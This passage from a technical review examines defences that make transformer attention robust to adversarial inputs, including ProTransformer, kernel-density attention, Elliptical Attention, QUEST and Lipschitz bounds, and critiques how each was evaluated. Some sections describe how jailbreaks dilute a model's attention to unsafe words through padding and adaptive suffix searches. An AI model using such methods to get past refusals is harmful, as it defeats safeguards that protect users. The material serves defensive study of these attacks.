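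Together, the two methods improved robustness to corruption on four transformers. Mean corruption error combines a model's error rates on the 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, and lower is better.

| Model | Clean accuracy: before | After | Corruption error: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 82.4% | 48.5 | 46.6 |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 84.0% | 54.4 | 51.9 |
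| RVT-B | 82.6% | 83.1% | 46.8 | 44.7 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9% | 84.3% | 46.1 | 43.7 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and clean accuracy also improves slightly, which is unusual for a robust design. On FAN, the most robust of the four, the diversity loss alone reduced the corruption error to 44.4 and pooling alone reduced it to 44.9. The largest improvements were on pixelation and the three kinds of noise. The error for Gaussian noise fell from 40.1 to 33.9, but that for elastic distortion rose from 61.6 to 62.1.

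Guo and colleagues tested on corrupted and unusual images, but not on deliberate attacks. Their training could conceivably help against adversarial patches, because a patch that captures every token's attention produces the identical attention rows that the loss penalises. But the loss applies only during training, on images without such patches, and nothing limits the attention scores that an attacker's patch can reach later. Pooling could help or hurt, because it dilutes an adversarial patch with its neighbours but also copies part of the patch into them.

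### When sharpening is the better defence

*Attention Slipping* (2025) finds the opposite problem in language models, that jailbreaks reduce the model's attention to the unsafe part of a request. It proposes sharpening attention instead of smoothing it as a defence. If a model refuses a request because it attends to the unsafe words, drawing attention away from them makes a refusal less likely.

An invented prompt illustrates the difference. Ten tokens carry the unsafe request and each has a score of 4, while 90 harmless tokens each have a score of 0. The request receives 86% of the attention. If the attacker adds 900 more harmless tokens, the request's share falls to 36%, although no token scores higher than those in the request. In this longer prompt, a temperature of 2 would reduce the share to 7%, while a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 97%.

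The result of smoothing or sharpening for any token follows from one formula. Write $\beta=1/T$, so that a higher $\beta$ means sharper attention. Differentiating the softmax weight gives

$$\frac{dw_i}{d\beta}=w_i\Bigl(s_i-\sum_k w_ks_k\Bigr).$$

The sum is the attention-weighted average score. Sharpening gives more attention to tokens that score above this average, and smoothing gives more to those below it. A defender should therefore smooth if the attacker's tokens have the highest scores, as in a successful patch attack, and sharpen if the tokens that need protection have the highest scores. The two proposals assume different attacks, so they don't contradict each other.

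Changing the attention temperature cannot undo some attacks. Jayasundara and colleagues' attacks on object detectors include equal scores as one of their targets, and equal scores produce equal weights at any temperature. If an attack shuffles the scores among the tokens, sharpening increases the weight on the wrong tokens, while smoothing reduces it without restoring the weights of the right ones.

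For images, too, the safer kind of attention can depend on the type of attack. Yuan and colleagues found that segmentation models with attention limited to local windows resisted adversarial patches better than models with global attention. They contrast this with earlier work by Mao and colleagues, in which local windows made classifiers less robust when the attacker slightly changed every pixel. Yuan and colleagues suggest that global attention lets a classifier use information from other parts of the image when the most important region is damaged. When the attack is a patch, global attention spreads the damage to other parts of the image.

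Choosing whether to smooth or sharpen attention is even harder in a model with hundreds of heads, because an attack can concentrate attention in some heads and dilute it in others. Kawasaki and Lee found a similar split between Qwen2's heads on agent tasks. A single temperature for the whole model would probably help some heads and harm others.

An attacker who knows whether the defender has raised or lowered the temperature can also switch methods. Suppose the attacker of the language model stops padding and instead finds ten harmless-looking tokens with a score of 5, one point above the request. With 90 other tokens at 0, the request receives 26% of the attention at a temperature of 1. Sharpening to 0.5 cuts this to 12%, because sharpening favours the highest-scoring tokens, which are now the attacker's.

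## Can an attention layer be built to resist outlying tokens?

An attention layer can limit how far one extreme token moves its output. But on images, the gains under strong attacks have been small, and such layers do little against many tokens with moderate values. Temperatures and caps change only the attention weights, so a token with an ordinary weight can still distort the output through an extreme value. Some designs address this with robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is badly wrong. Others change how the layer compares queries with keys.

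### Why one value can drag the output away

An attention layer's output is a weighted average of values, and every weighted average solves a least-squares problem. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, build their defence on this fact. If $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value, the output is the $z$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2.$$

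At the minimum, $\sum_j a_j(z-v_j)=0$. The weights add up to 1, so $z=\sum_j a_jv_j$, which is the ordinary attention output.

Squaring the distances gives extreme values a lot of influence. Suppose five tokens receive equal attention and have the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 101. Their average is 21, which is far from all five. If an attacker raises the last value to 1,001, the average rises to 201, and it can keep rising without limit.

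### Repeated reweighting

ProTransformer replaces the square with a penalty $\rho$ that grows more slowly:

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\sum_j a_j\,\rho(\lVert v_j-z\rVert).$$

This version usually has no direct formula for the best $z$, so the layer approaches it in steps. It starts from the ordinary attention output $z^{(0)}$. In each step it measures the distance $d_j=\lVert v_j-z^{(k)}\rVert$ from the current estimate to every value, reduces the weight of distant values, and averages again:

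$$z^{(k+1)}=\frac{\sum_j a_jw_jv_j}{\sum_j a_jw_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{\rho'(d_j)}{2d_j}.$$

The factor $w_j$ depends on the penalty. The table leaves out constants, which cancel in the fraction.

| Penalty | Factor at distance $d$ | Effect on a distant value |
|---|---|---|
| Square (ordinary attention) | $1$ | Keeps its full weight |
| Absolute error | $1/d$ | Loses weight in proportion to its distance |
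| Huber | $\min(1,\delta/d)$ | Keeps its full weight up to $\delta$, then loses weight |
| Minimax concave penalty (MCP) | $\max(1/d-1/\gamma,\,0)$ | Loses all its weight beyond $\gamma$ |

In the example with five values, absolute error gives the first step

$$\frac{4\times\frac{1}{20}\times1+\frac{1}{80}\times101}{4\times\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{80}}=\frac{1.4625}{0.2125}\approx6.9.$$

| Steps taken | Estimate | Distance to each 1 | Distance to 101 | Share of the outlier in the average |
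|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 94.1 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 99.6 | 0.4% |

The estimate approaches 1, the median of the five values. MCP can reach 1 faster. With a threshold $\gamma$ of 50, it removes the outlier in the first step and returns exactly 1. But with a threshold of 4, all five values are too far from the starting average of 21, so the layer removes them all, leaving nothing to average. The threshold therefore has to suit the model. Hou and colleagues use 4 as the default, but for one smaller text model they tried values from 0.2 to 0.6.

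They also prove that no step can increase the total penalty, because each step minimises a simpler curve that lies above the penalty and touches it at the current estimate. The proof shows that the procedure makes progress on its own objective, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can do.

Robust averaging works only if the outlier gets less than half of the attention. Suppose an attacker's token has 90% of it, and the four 1s share the rest. The ordinary output is 91, and one step with absolute error moves it to 99.8, closer to the attacker's value. In principle, a cap on attention weights would complement ProTransformer, because the cap limits how much attention a token can get and ProTransformer limits how far the token's value can shift the output.

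The layer also can't distinguish an attack from a rare but informative word. ProTransformer suppresses the 101 even if it comes from the one word in a review that reveals the writer's opinion. On the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA, Hou and colleagues found that absolute error and MCP reduced accuracy too much. For large models, they recommend penalties that leave small distances alone, such as Huber.

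### Results on text

ProTransformer needs no training because its layer can replace the attention layer in an already trained model. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of BERT (110 million parameters) at classifying AG News articles by topic. The four attacks replace words with similar ones, misspell them, or do both. "Trained on the attack" means Hou and colleagues added 1,000 texts altered by the same attack to the training data in every epoch (one pass through the data).

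| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| FreeLB | 94.2 | 38.0 | 42.8 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| Trained on the attack | 94.1 | 42.1 | 56.1 | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| ProTransformer (MCP) | 93.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| ProTransformer and training on the attack | 94.0 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Without retraining, ProTransformer did about as well as FreeLB, and combining it with adversarial training worked best. The attacks generated new text changes for each model. TextFooler averaged 335 queries per text against BERT and 377 against BERT with ProTransformer. These attacks rely mostly on the model's outputs rather than its gradients, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gain.

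The adversarial training in this comparison was fairly weak. It added only 1,000 attacked texts per epoch to AG News's 120,000 training articles, and BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was still rising in the fifth epoch, from 34.9% to 40.1%. More attacked examples or longer training might have produced a stronger baseline.

Some published results combine accuracy figures from different settings of the layer. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Hou and colleagues report that ProTransformer raised DistilBERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 7.9% to 28.2%, with a clean accuracy of 63.3%. Their more detailed results show that the last two figures come from different thresholds. A threshold of 0.2 gave 63.3% on clean data and 9.4% under attack, while a threshold of 0.4 gave 56.0% and 28.2%. A threshold of 0.3 was a reasonable compromise, at 62.4% and 20.6%.

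ProTransformer adds a moderate amount of computation. Ordinary attention takes about $2N^2D$ operations for $N$ tokens with vectors of length $D$, while ProTransformer with $K$ steps takes $(1+2K)N^2D$, or 3.5 times as many with the usual three steps. BERT's average time per run increased by a smaller factor, about 2.3, from 6.14 to 14.34 milliseconds, because a transformer also does work outside attention.

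### Jailbreaks with and without knowledge of the layer

The benefit was much smaller when attackers adapted to the layer. Hou and colleagues tested ProTransformer on Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, against an automated search that adds a meaningless suffix to a harmful request. The attackers built the suffixes on the ordinary Vicuna in the transfer test and searched directly against the modified model in the adaptive test. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. The adaptive results are for 20 queries, the highest query count reported.

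| Model | Transferred suffixes | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| ProTransformer, $\delta=0.3$ | 21.8 | 78.6 |
| ProTransformer, $\delta=0.5$ | 36.4 | 82.4 |

With $\delta=0.3$, the layer cut the attack success rate by 70 points against transferred suffixes but by only 9 points against adaptive ones. The best result, a success rate of 1.8% at $\delta=0.1$, comes from the transfer test, and the adaptive results don't include that setting. Hou and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.4 points in the adaptive test, but they chose the best of three settings separately for each number of queries.

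### One row from four models

The image results have a similar problem. Hou and colleagues put ProTransformer into a ViT with 86 million parameters and attacked it on CIFAR-10 using seven-step PGD. The four figures in their main result match four different settings, although the result appears to describe one model. The table shows accuracy in percent at three limits on how much each pixel can change.

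| Model | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 98.74 | 34.61 | 1.83 | 0.26 |
| ProTransformer, as published | 98.40 | 77.39 | 48.11 | 33.40 |
| 3 steps, $\gamma=2$ | 98.40 | 56.41 | 6.19 | 2.95 |
| 3 steps, $\gamma=4$ | 95.79 | 65.15 | 12.65 | 6.47 |
| 6 steps, $\gamma=4$ | 92.56 | 77.39 | 43.34 | 28.94 |
| 8 steps, $\gamma=4$ | 91.36 | 76.16 | 47.22 | 33.40 |
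| 9 steps, $\gamma=4$ | 90.76 | 75.56 | 48.11 | 33.17 |

The setting that keeps 98.40% clean accuracy offers almost no protection against attacks limited to 8/255. The settings that do well at that limit lose about seven percentage points of clean accuracy. Running eight steps takes 8.5 times as many attention operations as an ordinary layer.

Gradient masking may account for part of the remaining gain. PGD can use the same gradients as FGSM over more iterations, so a well-run PGD attack should do at least as much damage. It does on the ordinary ViT at 1/255, where accuracy is 34.61% under PGD and 60.43% under FGSM. With six reweighting steps, however, accuracy is 77.39% under PGD and 76.01% under FGSM, and PGD is also the weaker attack with four and five steps. Gradients do pass through the layer, since PGD breaks some settings almost completely, but they seem to become less useful to the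 attacker as the number of reweighting steps grows.

The attack's step size may also have contributed. It was about 2/255, twice the smallest perturbation limit, so each PGD step could move from one edge of the permitted range to the other. But the same step size worked well against the ordinary ViT, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Accuracy at 8/255 rose from 6.47% with three steps to 33.40% with eight, although Hou and colleagues say that three steps come close to the final estimate. This is another reason for caution. Clean accuracy fell over the same range, so the later steps evidently still changed the output. They may have made the estimate more robust, the gradients harder for an attack to follow, or both.

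A test with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, would help distinguish these explanations. An attacker could also run the robust layer normally but compute gradients as if it were an ordinary attention layer. Hou and colleagues' image tests include neither AutoAttack nor an adversarially trained model.

### Attention as density estimation

ProTransformer looks for outlying values. Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, look for outlying keys as well. They treat each key and its value as a data point, and attention as a way of predicting the value that belongs to a new query. The prediction is an average in which nearby keys count more:

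$$\hat f(q)=\frac{\sum_j v_j\,\kappa(q-k_j)}{\sum_j \kappa(q-k_j)},\qquad \kappa(u)=e^{-\lVert u\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The function $\kappa$ is a bell-shaped bump around each key. Expanding the square gives

$$-\frac{\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert q\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The query's length is the same in every term, so it cancels in the fraction. If all keys have the same length, their length cancels too, and setting $\sigma^2=\sqrt{d_k}$ gives exactly the standard softmax attention.

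The sum of bumps in the denominator is a kernel density estimate, which measures how common keys are in each region of the vector space. The numerator relies on a similar estimate for keys and values together. Han and colleagues point out that such an estimate is itself a least-squares average, this time of bumps instead of numbers, so robust statistics can be applied to it as well. They propose three versions:

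- RKDE replaces the square with a robust penalty, as ProTransformer does, and so gives less weight to isolated data points. To save time, it takes only one reweighting step.
- SPKDE scales up the density estimate and finds the closest weighted sum of bumps whose weights still add up to 1. This moves weight from sparse regions to dense ones, but the layer must solve an optimisation problem each time.
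- Median of means (MoM) draws several random subsets of tokens, measures how close each subset's keys are to the query on average, and computes attention only within the subset that has the median result.

An isolated key distorts a density estimate less than the value 101 distorted the average of five numbers. Every bump has the same height and width, so a distant key adds one misplaced bump and can't affect the rest. A key that an attacker has moved close to the queries is more dangerous. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the keys and queries of trained models often form separate clusters, so a key that moves towards the queries may end up isolated from the other keys. RKDE and SPKDE could then detect it as an outlier, but several such keys would form a dense region of their own.

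Median of means normally works because most subsets contain no outlier. In the language experiments, each subset was 80% as long as the full text. A given token would appear in 80% of subsets, or about 55% if a subset can include the same token twice. Most subsets would therefore contain the attacker's token, and the median one probably would too. If the method still helps, one reason may be that the model learns during training to cope with missing tokens, as S-Attend does through random masking.

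Han and colleagues trained small ViTs with 5.7 million parameters on ImageNet, using the robust layers in both training and testing. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 1/255, and PGD ran for 20 steps. SPSA estimates gradients by making small random changes to the image and observing the model's output. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attention | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
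| Ordinary | 72.23 | 52.61 | 41.84 | 48.34 |
| RKDE (Huber) | 72.83 | 55.83 | 44.15 | 52.42 |
| SPKDE | 73.22 | 56.03 | 44.51 | 52.64 |
| MoM | 71.94 | 55.76 | 43.78 | 49.38 |

The gains under PGD are between 1.9 and 2.7 points. PGD damaged every model more than FGSM and SPSA did, so these results show no sign of gradient masking. MoM ran at about the same speed as ordinary attention. SPKDE had the best accuracy, but Han and colleagues left it out of their speed comparison because it needs so much computation.

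### Weighting directions in feature space

Ordinary attention treats all the entries of a query and key alike. Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024), in *Elliptical Attention*, multiply each entry by a factor $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{q_i^{T}Mk_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad M=\text{diag}(m_1,m_2,\dots).$$

The name comes from the shape of the region around a query in which keys count as close. This region is a sphere if the factors are all equal. Otherwise it is an ellipsoid, stretched in the directions where differences matter less. The layer computes the factors by measuring how much each entry of the value vectors changes from one layer to the next. It then divides all the factors by the largest, so the most variable entry gets a factor of 1.

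With a query $(1,1)$ and keys $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, both scores are 2 without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so each key receives half the attention. If the factors for the two entries are 1 and 0.1, the second key's score drops to 0.2 and its attention weight to 14%. An attacker who relies on the second entry loses most of the effect, but one who can compute the factors can concentrate on the first entry, where the layer offers no additional protection.

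Nielsen and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the output can change when noise alters the query, and smaller factors lower this limit. However, the proof assumes the keys and values stay fixed, and someone who changes an image changes all three. Training can also enlarge the keys and cancel some of the benefit. Small factors shrink the scores much as a high temperature does, so part of the layer's effect may simply be smoothing.

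Elliptical Attention adds no learnable parameters. When Nielsen and colleagues compared speed and memory use on ImageNet, they found it more efficient than the other robust designs they tested, including RKDE and MoM.

### Keys on a sphere

QUEST changes the lengths of vectors instead of their directions. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, rescale every key to length 1, which places all keys on a sphere, but leave the queries and values unchanged. They also drop the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The score is then

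$$q_i\cdot\frac{k_j}{\lVert k_j\rVert}=\lVert q_i\rVert\cos\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the query and the key. In ordinary attention, a key that is ten times as long produces a score ten times as large for every query. With QUEST, a token can gain attention only if its key points in a direction that suits the query.

All scores for a query now lie between $-\lVert q_i\rVert$ and $\lVert q_i\rVert$. With $N$ tokens, no single token's attention weight can exceed

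$$\frac{1}{1+(N-1)e^{-2\lVert q_i\rVert}}.$$

For an image with 197 tokens, this limit is 22% for a query of length 2 and 94% for one of length 4. It is much looser than RAM's fixed cap, especially because an attacker who alters the image may also be able to lengthen the queries. A single key can still match many queries if they point in the same direction.

The main purpose of QUEST is to make training more stable. Govindarajan and colleagues gave small transformers a task in which half of the training examples contained a misleading shortcut. Models with ordinary attention often learned the shortcut, and the keys of the tokens that marked it kept getting longer. Models with QUEST learned the correct rule in 58% of runs over a wide range of training settings, the best overall rate among the methods compared. Rescaling both queries and keys almost never worked, because their lengths contained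 information that the task required.

This may also improve robustness. In a photograph of several macaws, a model with ordinary attention relied on a few of the birds and misclassified the image when noise covered those birds. The QUEST model spread its attention more evenly over the birds and still recognised them. QUEST adds little computation because it only rescales the keys, but Govindarajan and colleagues trained their models with it from the start.

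### An outside test of Elliptical Attention

Govindarajan and colleagues also trained and attacked models that use Elliptical Attention, providing an independent check of the method. They followed the test procedure of Nielsen and colleagues, who limited the change per pixel to 1/255. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of small ViTs trained on clean ImageNet images. Accuracies are comparable only within each group's results.

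| Tested by | Attention | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues | Ordinary | 72.23 | 52.61 | 41.84 | 48.34 | 26.08 |
| | Elliptical | 72.36 | 54.64 | 44.96 | 56.55 | 27.45 |
| Govindarajan and colleagues | Ordinary | 72.50 | 54.23 | 43.65 | 47.17 | 26.57 |
| | Elliptical | 71.53 | 55.96 | 46.30 | 57.96 | 27.35 |
| | QUEST | 73.33 | 56.90 | 45.26 | 50.70 | 27.29 |
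| | Elliptical and QUEST | 72.48 | 56.39 | 47.25 | 59.15 | 28.54 |

The retest broadly reproduced the gains in robustness, but the slight gain in clean accuracy became a loss of about one point. Across the two tests, the benefit of Elliptical Attention was 8 to 11 points under SPSA, about 3 under PGD, and only 0.8 to 1.4 under AutoAttack. SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs, so a layer can make this attack less effective without removing many adversarial examples. AutoAttack did the most damage, so it gives the best estimate of robustness here.

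The fooling rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes a model to misclassify, measures robustness separately from ordinary accuracy. In tests by Govindarajan and colleagues, AutoAttack's fooling rate was 63.4% for the ordinary model, 62.8% with QUEST, 61.8% with Elliptical Attention, and 60.6% with both. Less than half of QUEST's 0.7-point accuracy advantage under AutoAttack therefore comes from classifying more clean images correctly, and the rest comes from its slightly lower fooling rate.

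Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these small gains. When Nielsen and colleagues ran AutoAttack's components separately, a gradient attack cut Elliptical Attention's accuracy to 29.69%, while a random search that uses no gradients cut it only to 47.25%. If the layer had masked its gradients, the random search would probably have done better relative to the gradient attack. Elliptical Attention also raised the accuracy of FAN, a stronger transformer, under AutoAttack by 1.25 points from 33.29%.

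The kernel-density layers did not receive a similar check. Nielsen and colleagues include them in their comparison, but most of the figures for earlier models repeat those of Han and colleagues. In the row for the density-based model, five of the eight figures match those Han and colleagues reported for a different model, which combines MoM with another attention design.

Reused figures are also a problem in the language tests. Both groups replaced some words of Wikipedia articles with "AAA" and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Han and colleagues report 74.6 for an ordinary transformer, 55.0 for SPKDE and 52.1 for MoM. Nielsen and colleagues report 52.6 for Elliptical Attention, repeat the 74.6 for the ordinary model, and state a replacement rate of 2.5%. Govindarajan and colleagues state the same rate but measured only 46.4 for an ordinary transformer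 of the same size, and 46.3 for QUEST. The attacks must have differed, so the benefit of Elliptical Attention on this task is uncertain.

### Is adversarial training a better alternative?

The main image comparisons for all four designs leave out adversarially trained models, so they don't show whether changing the attention layer works better than adversarial training. Adversarial training takes extra computation during training but usually adds none when the model is in use, whereas ProTransformer adds computation in use but needs none during training. A fair comparison would apply both defences to the same model, report clean accuracy at the same settings used under attack, and run AutoAttack at several perturbation limits.

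A limit of 1/255 is very small. The attacks on object detectors by Jayasundara and colleagues and on vision-language models by Zhang and colleagues allowed changes eight times as large. Even at 1/255, AutoAttack made the models with Elliptical Attention or QUEST misclassify more than 60% of the images they had classified correctly. Neither layer comes close to securing a model that has not had adversarial training.

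The text results suggest that robust attention and adversarial training can complement each other. Under TextFooler, ProTransformer alone raised BERT's accuracy by 19.5 points, training on the attack alone raised it by 22.4, and the two together raised it by 37.1. This may not hold for images. When Yuan and colleagues added adversarial training to RAM for segmentation, the results were little better than with RAM alone.

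### Moderate values and many tokens

Robust averages limit the influence of unusual values, so an attacker can choose values that look ordinary. Suppose nine tokens receive equal attention and their values are the integers from −4 to 4. The mean and the median are both 0. An attacker then replaces the two lowest values with the same higher number.

| Attacker's two values | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
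| 1,000 | 223 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2 |

The median prevents the large error in the first row, but in the second row it moves slightly further than the average does. An attacker who controls five of the nine tokens can move the median anywhere. MCP would remove the two values of 1,000 completely but only reduce the weight of two 5s, unless its threshold were so low that it also removed legitimate values.

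Measurements on BERT suggest that real attacks often fall in this middle range. Hou and colleagues compared the values of attacked words in IMDB film reviews with the layer's clean output. The squared distance averaged 6.2 to 8.1 depending on the layer, or a distance of about 2.5 to 2.8. With their default threshold of 4, a typical attacked word therefore loses some of its weight but stays in the average.

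This limit applies differently to each design. QUEST prevents a token from gaining attention through a long key, but the attacker can still change the key's direction or the value. Elliptical Attention gives little weight to some directions, but an attacker can use the others. The density-based layers reduce the weight of isolated points, but they can treat a group of similar attacked tokens as a normal part of the input.

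The image tests are also a poor match for the theory. Outlier removal should work best against a patch attack, which corrupts a few tokens and leaves the rest intact. FGSM, PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack, as used in these tests, can slightly change every patch, leaving no clean majority for a robust average to rely on. The results therefore provide little evidence about adversarial patches, against which these layers might do better.

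On text, ProTransformer helped less when attackers had to make less conspicuous changes. Hou and colleagues tested it on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and varied how similar TextFooler's replacement words had to be to the originals. At a minimum similarity of 0.5, ProTransformer cut the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 47.3%. At 0.9, the attack was much weaker even without ProTransformer, which reduced its success rate only from 15.1% to 10.9%.

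## What do mathematical bounds on attention guarantee?

A mathematical bound can guarantee that no attack within a stated limit changes a classifier's answer, including attacks nobody has tried. Robust accuracy can't guarantee this because it is measured against known attacks. Researchers have proved several bounds on how fast an attention layer's output can change as its input changes, but these are far too loose to protect a whole transformer. Taking a vote among a model's predictions on many altered copies of an input gives more useful guarantees.

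### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function $f$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert_2.$$

A classifier's output is a list of class scores, and its margin $m$ is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field, show that a perturbation $\delta$ can't change the label as long as

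$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The factor of $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which the attack lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount. If the list of scores moves a distance $t$, each of these two scores then changes by $t/\sqrt2$, so the margin shrinks by $\sqrt2\,t$.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If these range from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes each by 1/255, the total change has an $L_2$ length of 1.52. With a margin of 3, the classifier's Lipschitz constant would have to be below 1.4 to rule out every such attack. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't help, because it would multiply both the margin and the constant by ten.

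This is hard in deep networks. The standard bound for a network multiplies the constants of successive layers, and a residual connection adds 1 to the constant of the step it surrounds. ViT-Base has 24 such steps, half of them attention and half MLPs. Even if every step had a constant of 1, the bound would be $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Keeping the product below 1.4 would require each step to have a constant of at most 0.014.

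The true constant is usually much smaller than the product, which assumes that each layer most magnifies what the layer before it magnified most. But a guarantee needs a proven upper limit, so CLEVER, which estimates the constant from sampled gradients, gives no formal certificate, as Luo and colleagues point out.

### Standard attention has no global constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their proof considers a token whose vector is zero, which makes all its attention scores zero. It therefore attends equally to all $N$ tokens, and its output is their average. If the other tokens are far apart, a tiny change to the zero vector makes the scores very unequal, and the output moves sharply towards one end of their range.

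In the simplest case, each token is a single number and the values are the tokens themselves. If $a$ is the product of the query and key weights, the output of the zero token changes at the rate

$$a\,\text{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N$$

as that token moves. The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the rate. With three tokens at 0, 10 and −10 and $a=1$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8.

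Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance. In their version, the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q_i-k_j\rVert_2^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Distant tokens now receive almost no attention, so they can't move the output far. The next table gives the rate of change at zero for three tokens at 0, $t$ and $-t$, with all weights and the divisor set to 1.

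| $t$ | Dot-product attention | Distance-based attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.0 |

The guarantee requires queries and keys to use the same matrix, which restricts what the layer can learn. Kim and colleagues also add a fixed linear step for the proof. Their bound on the constant doesn't depend on the size of the tokens, but it grows with the number of tokens $N$, as $\sqrt N\log N$ when changes are measured by $L_2$ length and as $\log N$ when measured by the largest single entry. They developed the layer mainly for invertible networks, which need a constant below 1, rather than as a defence.

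A finite constant can still be large. In *SpecFormer*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-Base with distance-based attention on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Its accuracy under a short PGD attack was 18.80%, compared with 31.88% for ordinary attention. Under AutoAttack the two were closer, at 8.33% and 9.12%. Hu and colleagues suggest that such strict constraints may make a model less able to fit the data.

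### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Real attention layers don't receive arbitrarily large inputs, because transformers normalise each token's vector. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a bound for $n$ tokens that are each no longer than $R$. Let $C=W_QW_K^T/\sqrt{d_k}$ combine the query and key matrices, and let $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ be the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The constant of one attention head is then at most

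$$\sqrt3\,\lVert W_V\rVert\sqrt{\lVert C\rVert^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

For long sequences, this bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens and the square of the token vectors' length. The square root arises because many tokens can attend to the same one. If all 197 tokens of a ViT-Base image give their full attention to one token, moving that token by 1 moves all 197 outputs by 1, a combined change of length $\sqrt{197}\approx14$. A patch that captures all the attention creates this situation. If all tokens are identical, however, the local Lipschitz constant is only $\lVert W_V\rVert$, regardless of the number of tokens.

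Castin and colleagues also proved that, for realistic sequence lengths, some inputs make the local Lipschitz constant grow as $\sqrt n$, up to a constant factor. On ordinary text of up to 100 tokens, they measured slower growth, close to $n^{1/4}$, in BERT and in an untrained GPT-2. At that rate, going from 25 to 100 tokens would raise the local constant by about 40%, compared with 100% in the worst case. In a trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer texts also produced token vectors with larger norms.

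To reach the worst case in BERT, they placed one token vector far from a group of identical ones and fed these vectors directly to the attention layer. They did not look for text that would produce such vectors, so the test confirms the mathematics but does not demonstrate an attack.

Normalisation keeps attention's inputs small enough for a bound, but it makes the whole network harder to certify. LayerNorm, the usual method, divides a token's entries by their standard deviation. As Luo and colleagues note, it can therefore magnify changes without limit as the entries become nearly equal.

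### When is concentrated attention more sensitive?

The bound by Castin and colleagues has to hold for every arrangement of tokens within the radius. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, instead used the attention weights that a particular input produces. Their bound depends on the derivative of softmax, which for a row of weights $p$ is the matrix

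$$J(p)=\text{diag}(p)-pp^T.$$

If one token has weight $w$ and another has the rest, this matrix can stretch a change in the scores by at most $2w(1-w)$. This factor is 0.5 when the two weights are equal, 0.18 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one token has all the weight. When attention is spread evenly over $N$ tokens, the factor is $1/N$, which is small when $N$ is large. Softmax is therefore most sensitive when two tokens split the weight evenly.

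The derivative covers only changes in the attention weights. Attacks can also work through the values, so the bound has a term for each route:

$$\lVert W_V\rVert\Bigl(\lVert P\rVert+2\lVert X\rVert^2\lVert C\rVert\max_i\lVert J(p_i)\rVert\Bigr).$$

Here $X$ holds the token vectors, $P$ is the attention map, and $p_i$ is its row $i$. The first term describes how far a change in the values can spread. For example, one head of ViT-Base processes 197 tokens of 768 entries each. If the learned matrices have a stretch factor of 1 and normalisation gives each token a length of $\sqrt{768}\approx27.7$, then $\lVert C\rVert$ is at most 1/8 and $\lVert X\rVert^2$ is at most $197\times768=151{,}296$.

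| Where every token attends | Softmax derivative | $\lVert P\rVert$ | Whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| To itself only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| To one shared token | 0 | 14.0 | 14 |
| To all tokens equally | 0.005 | 1 | 193 |
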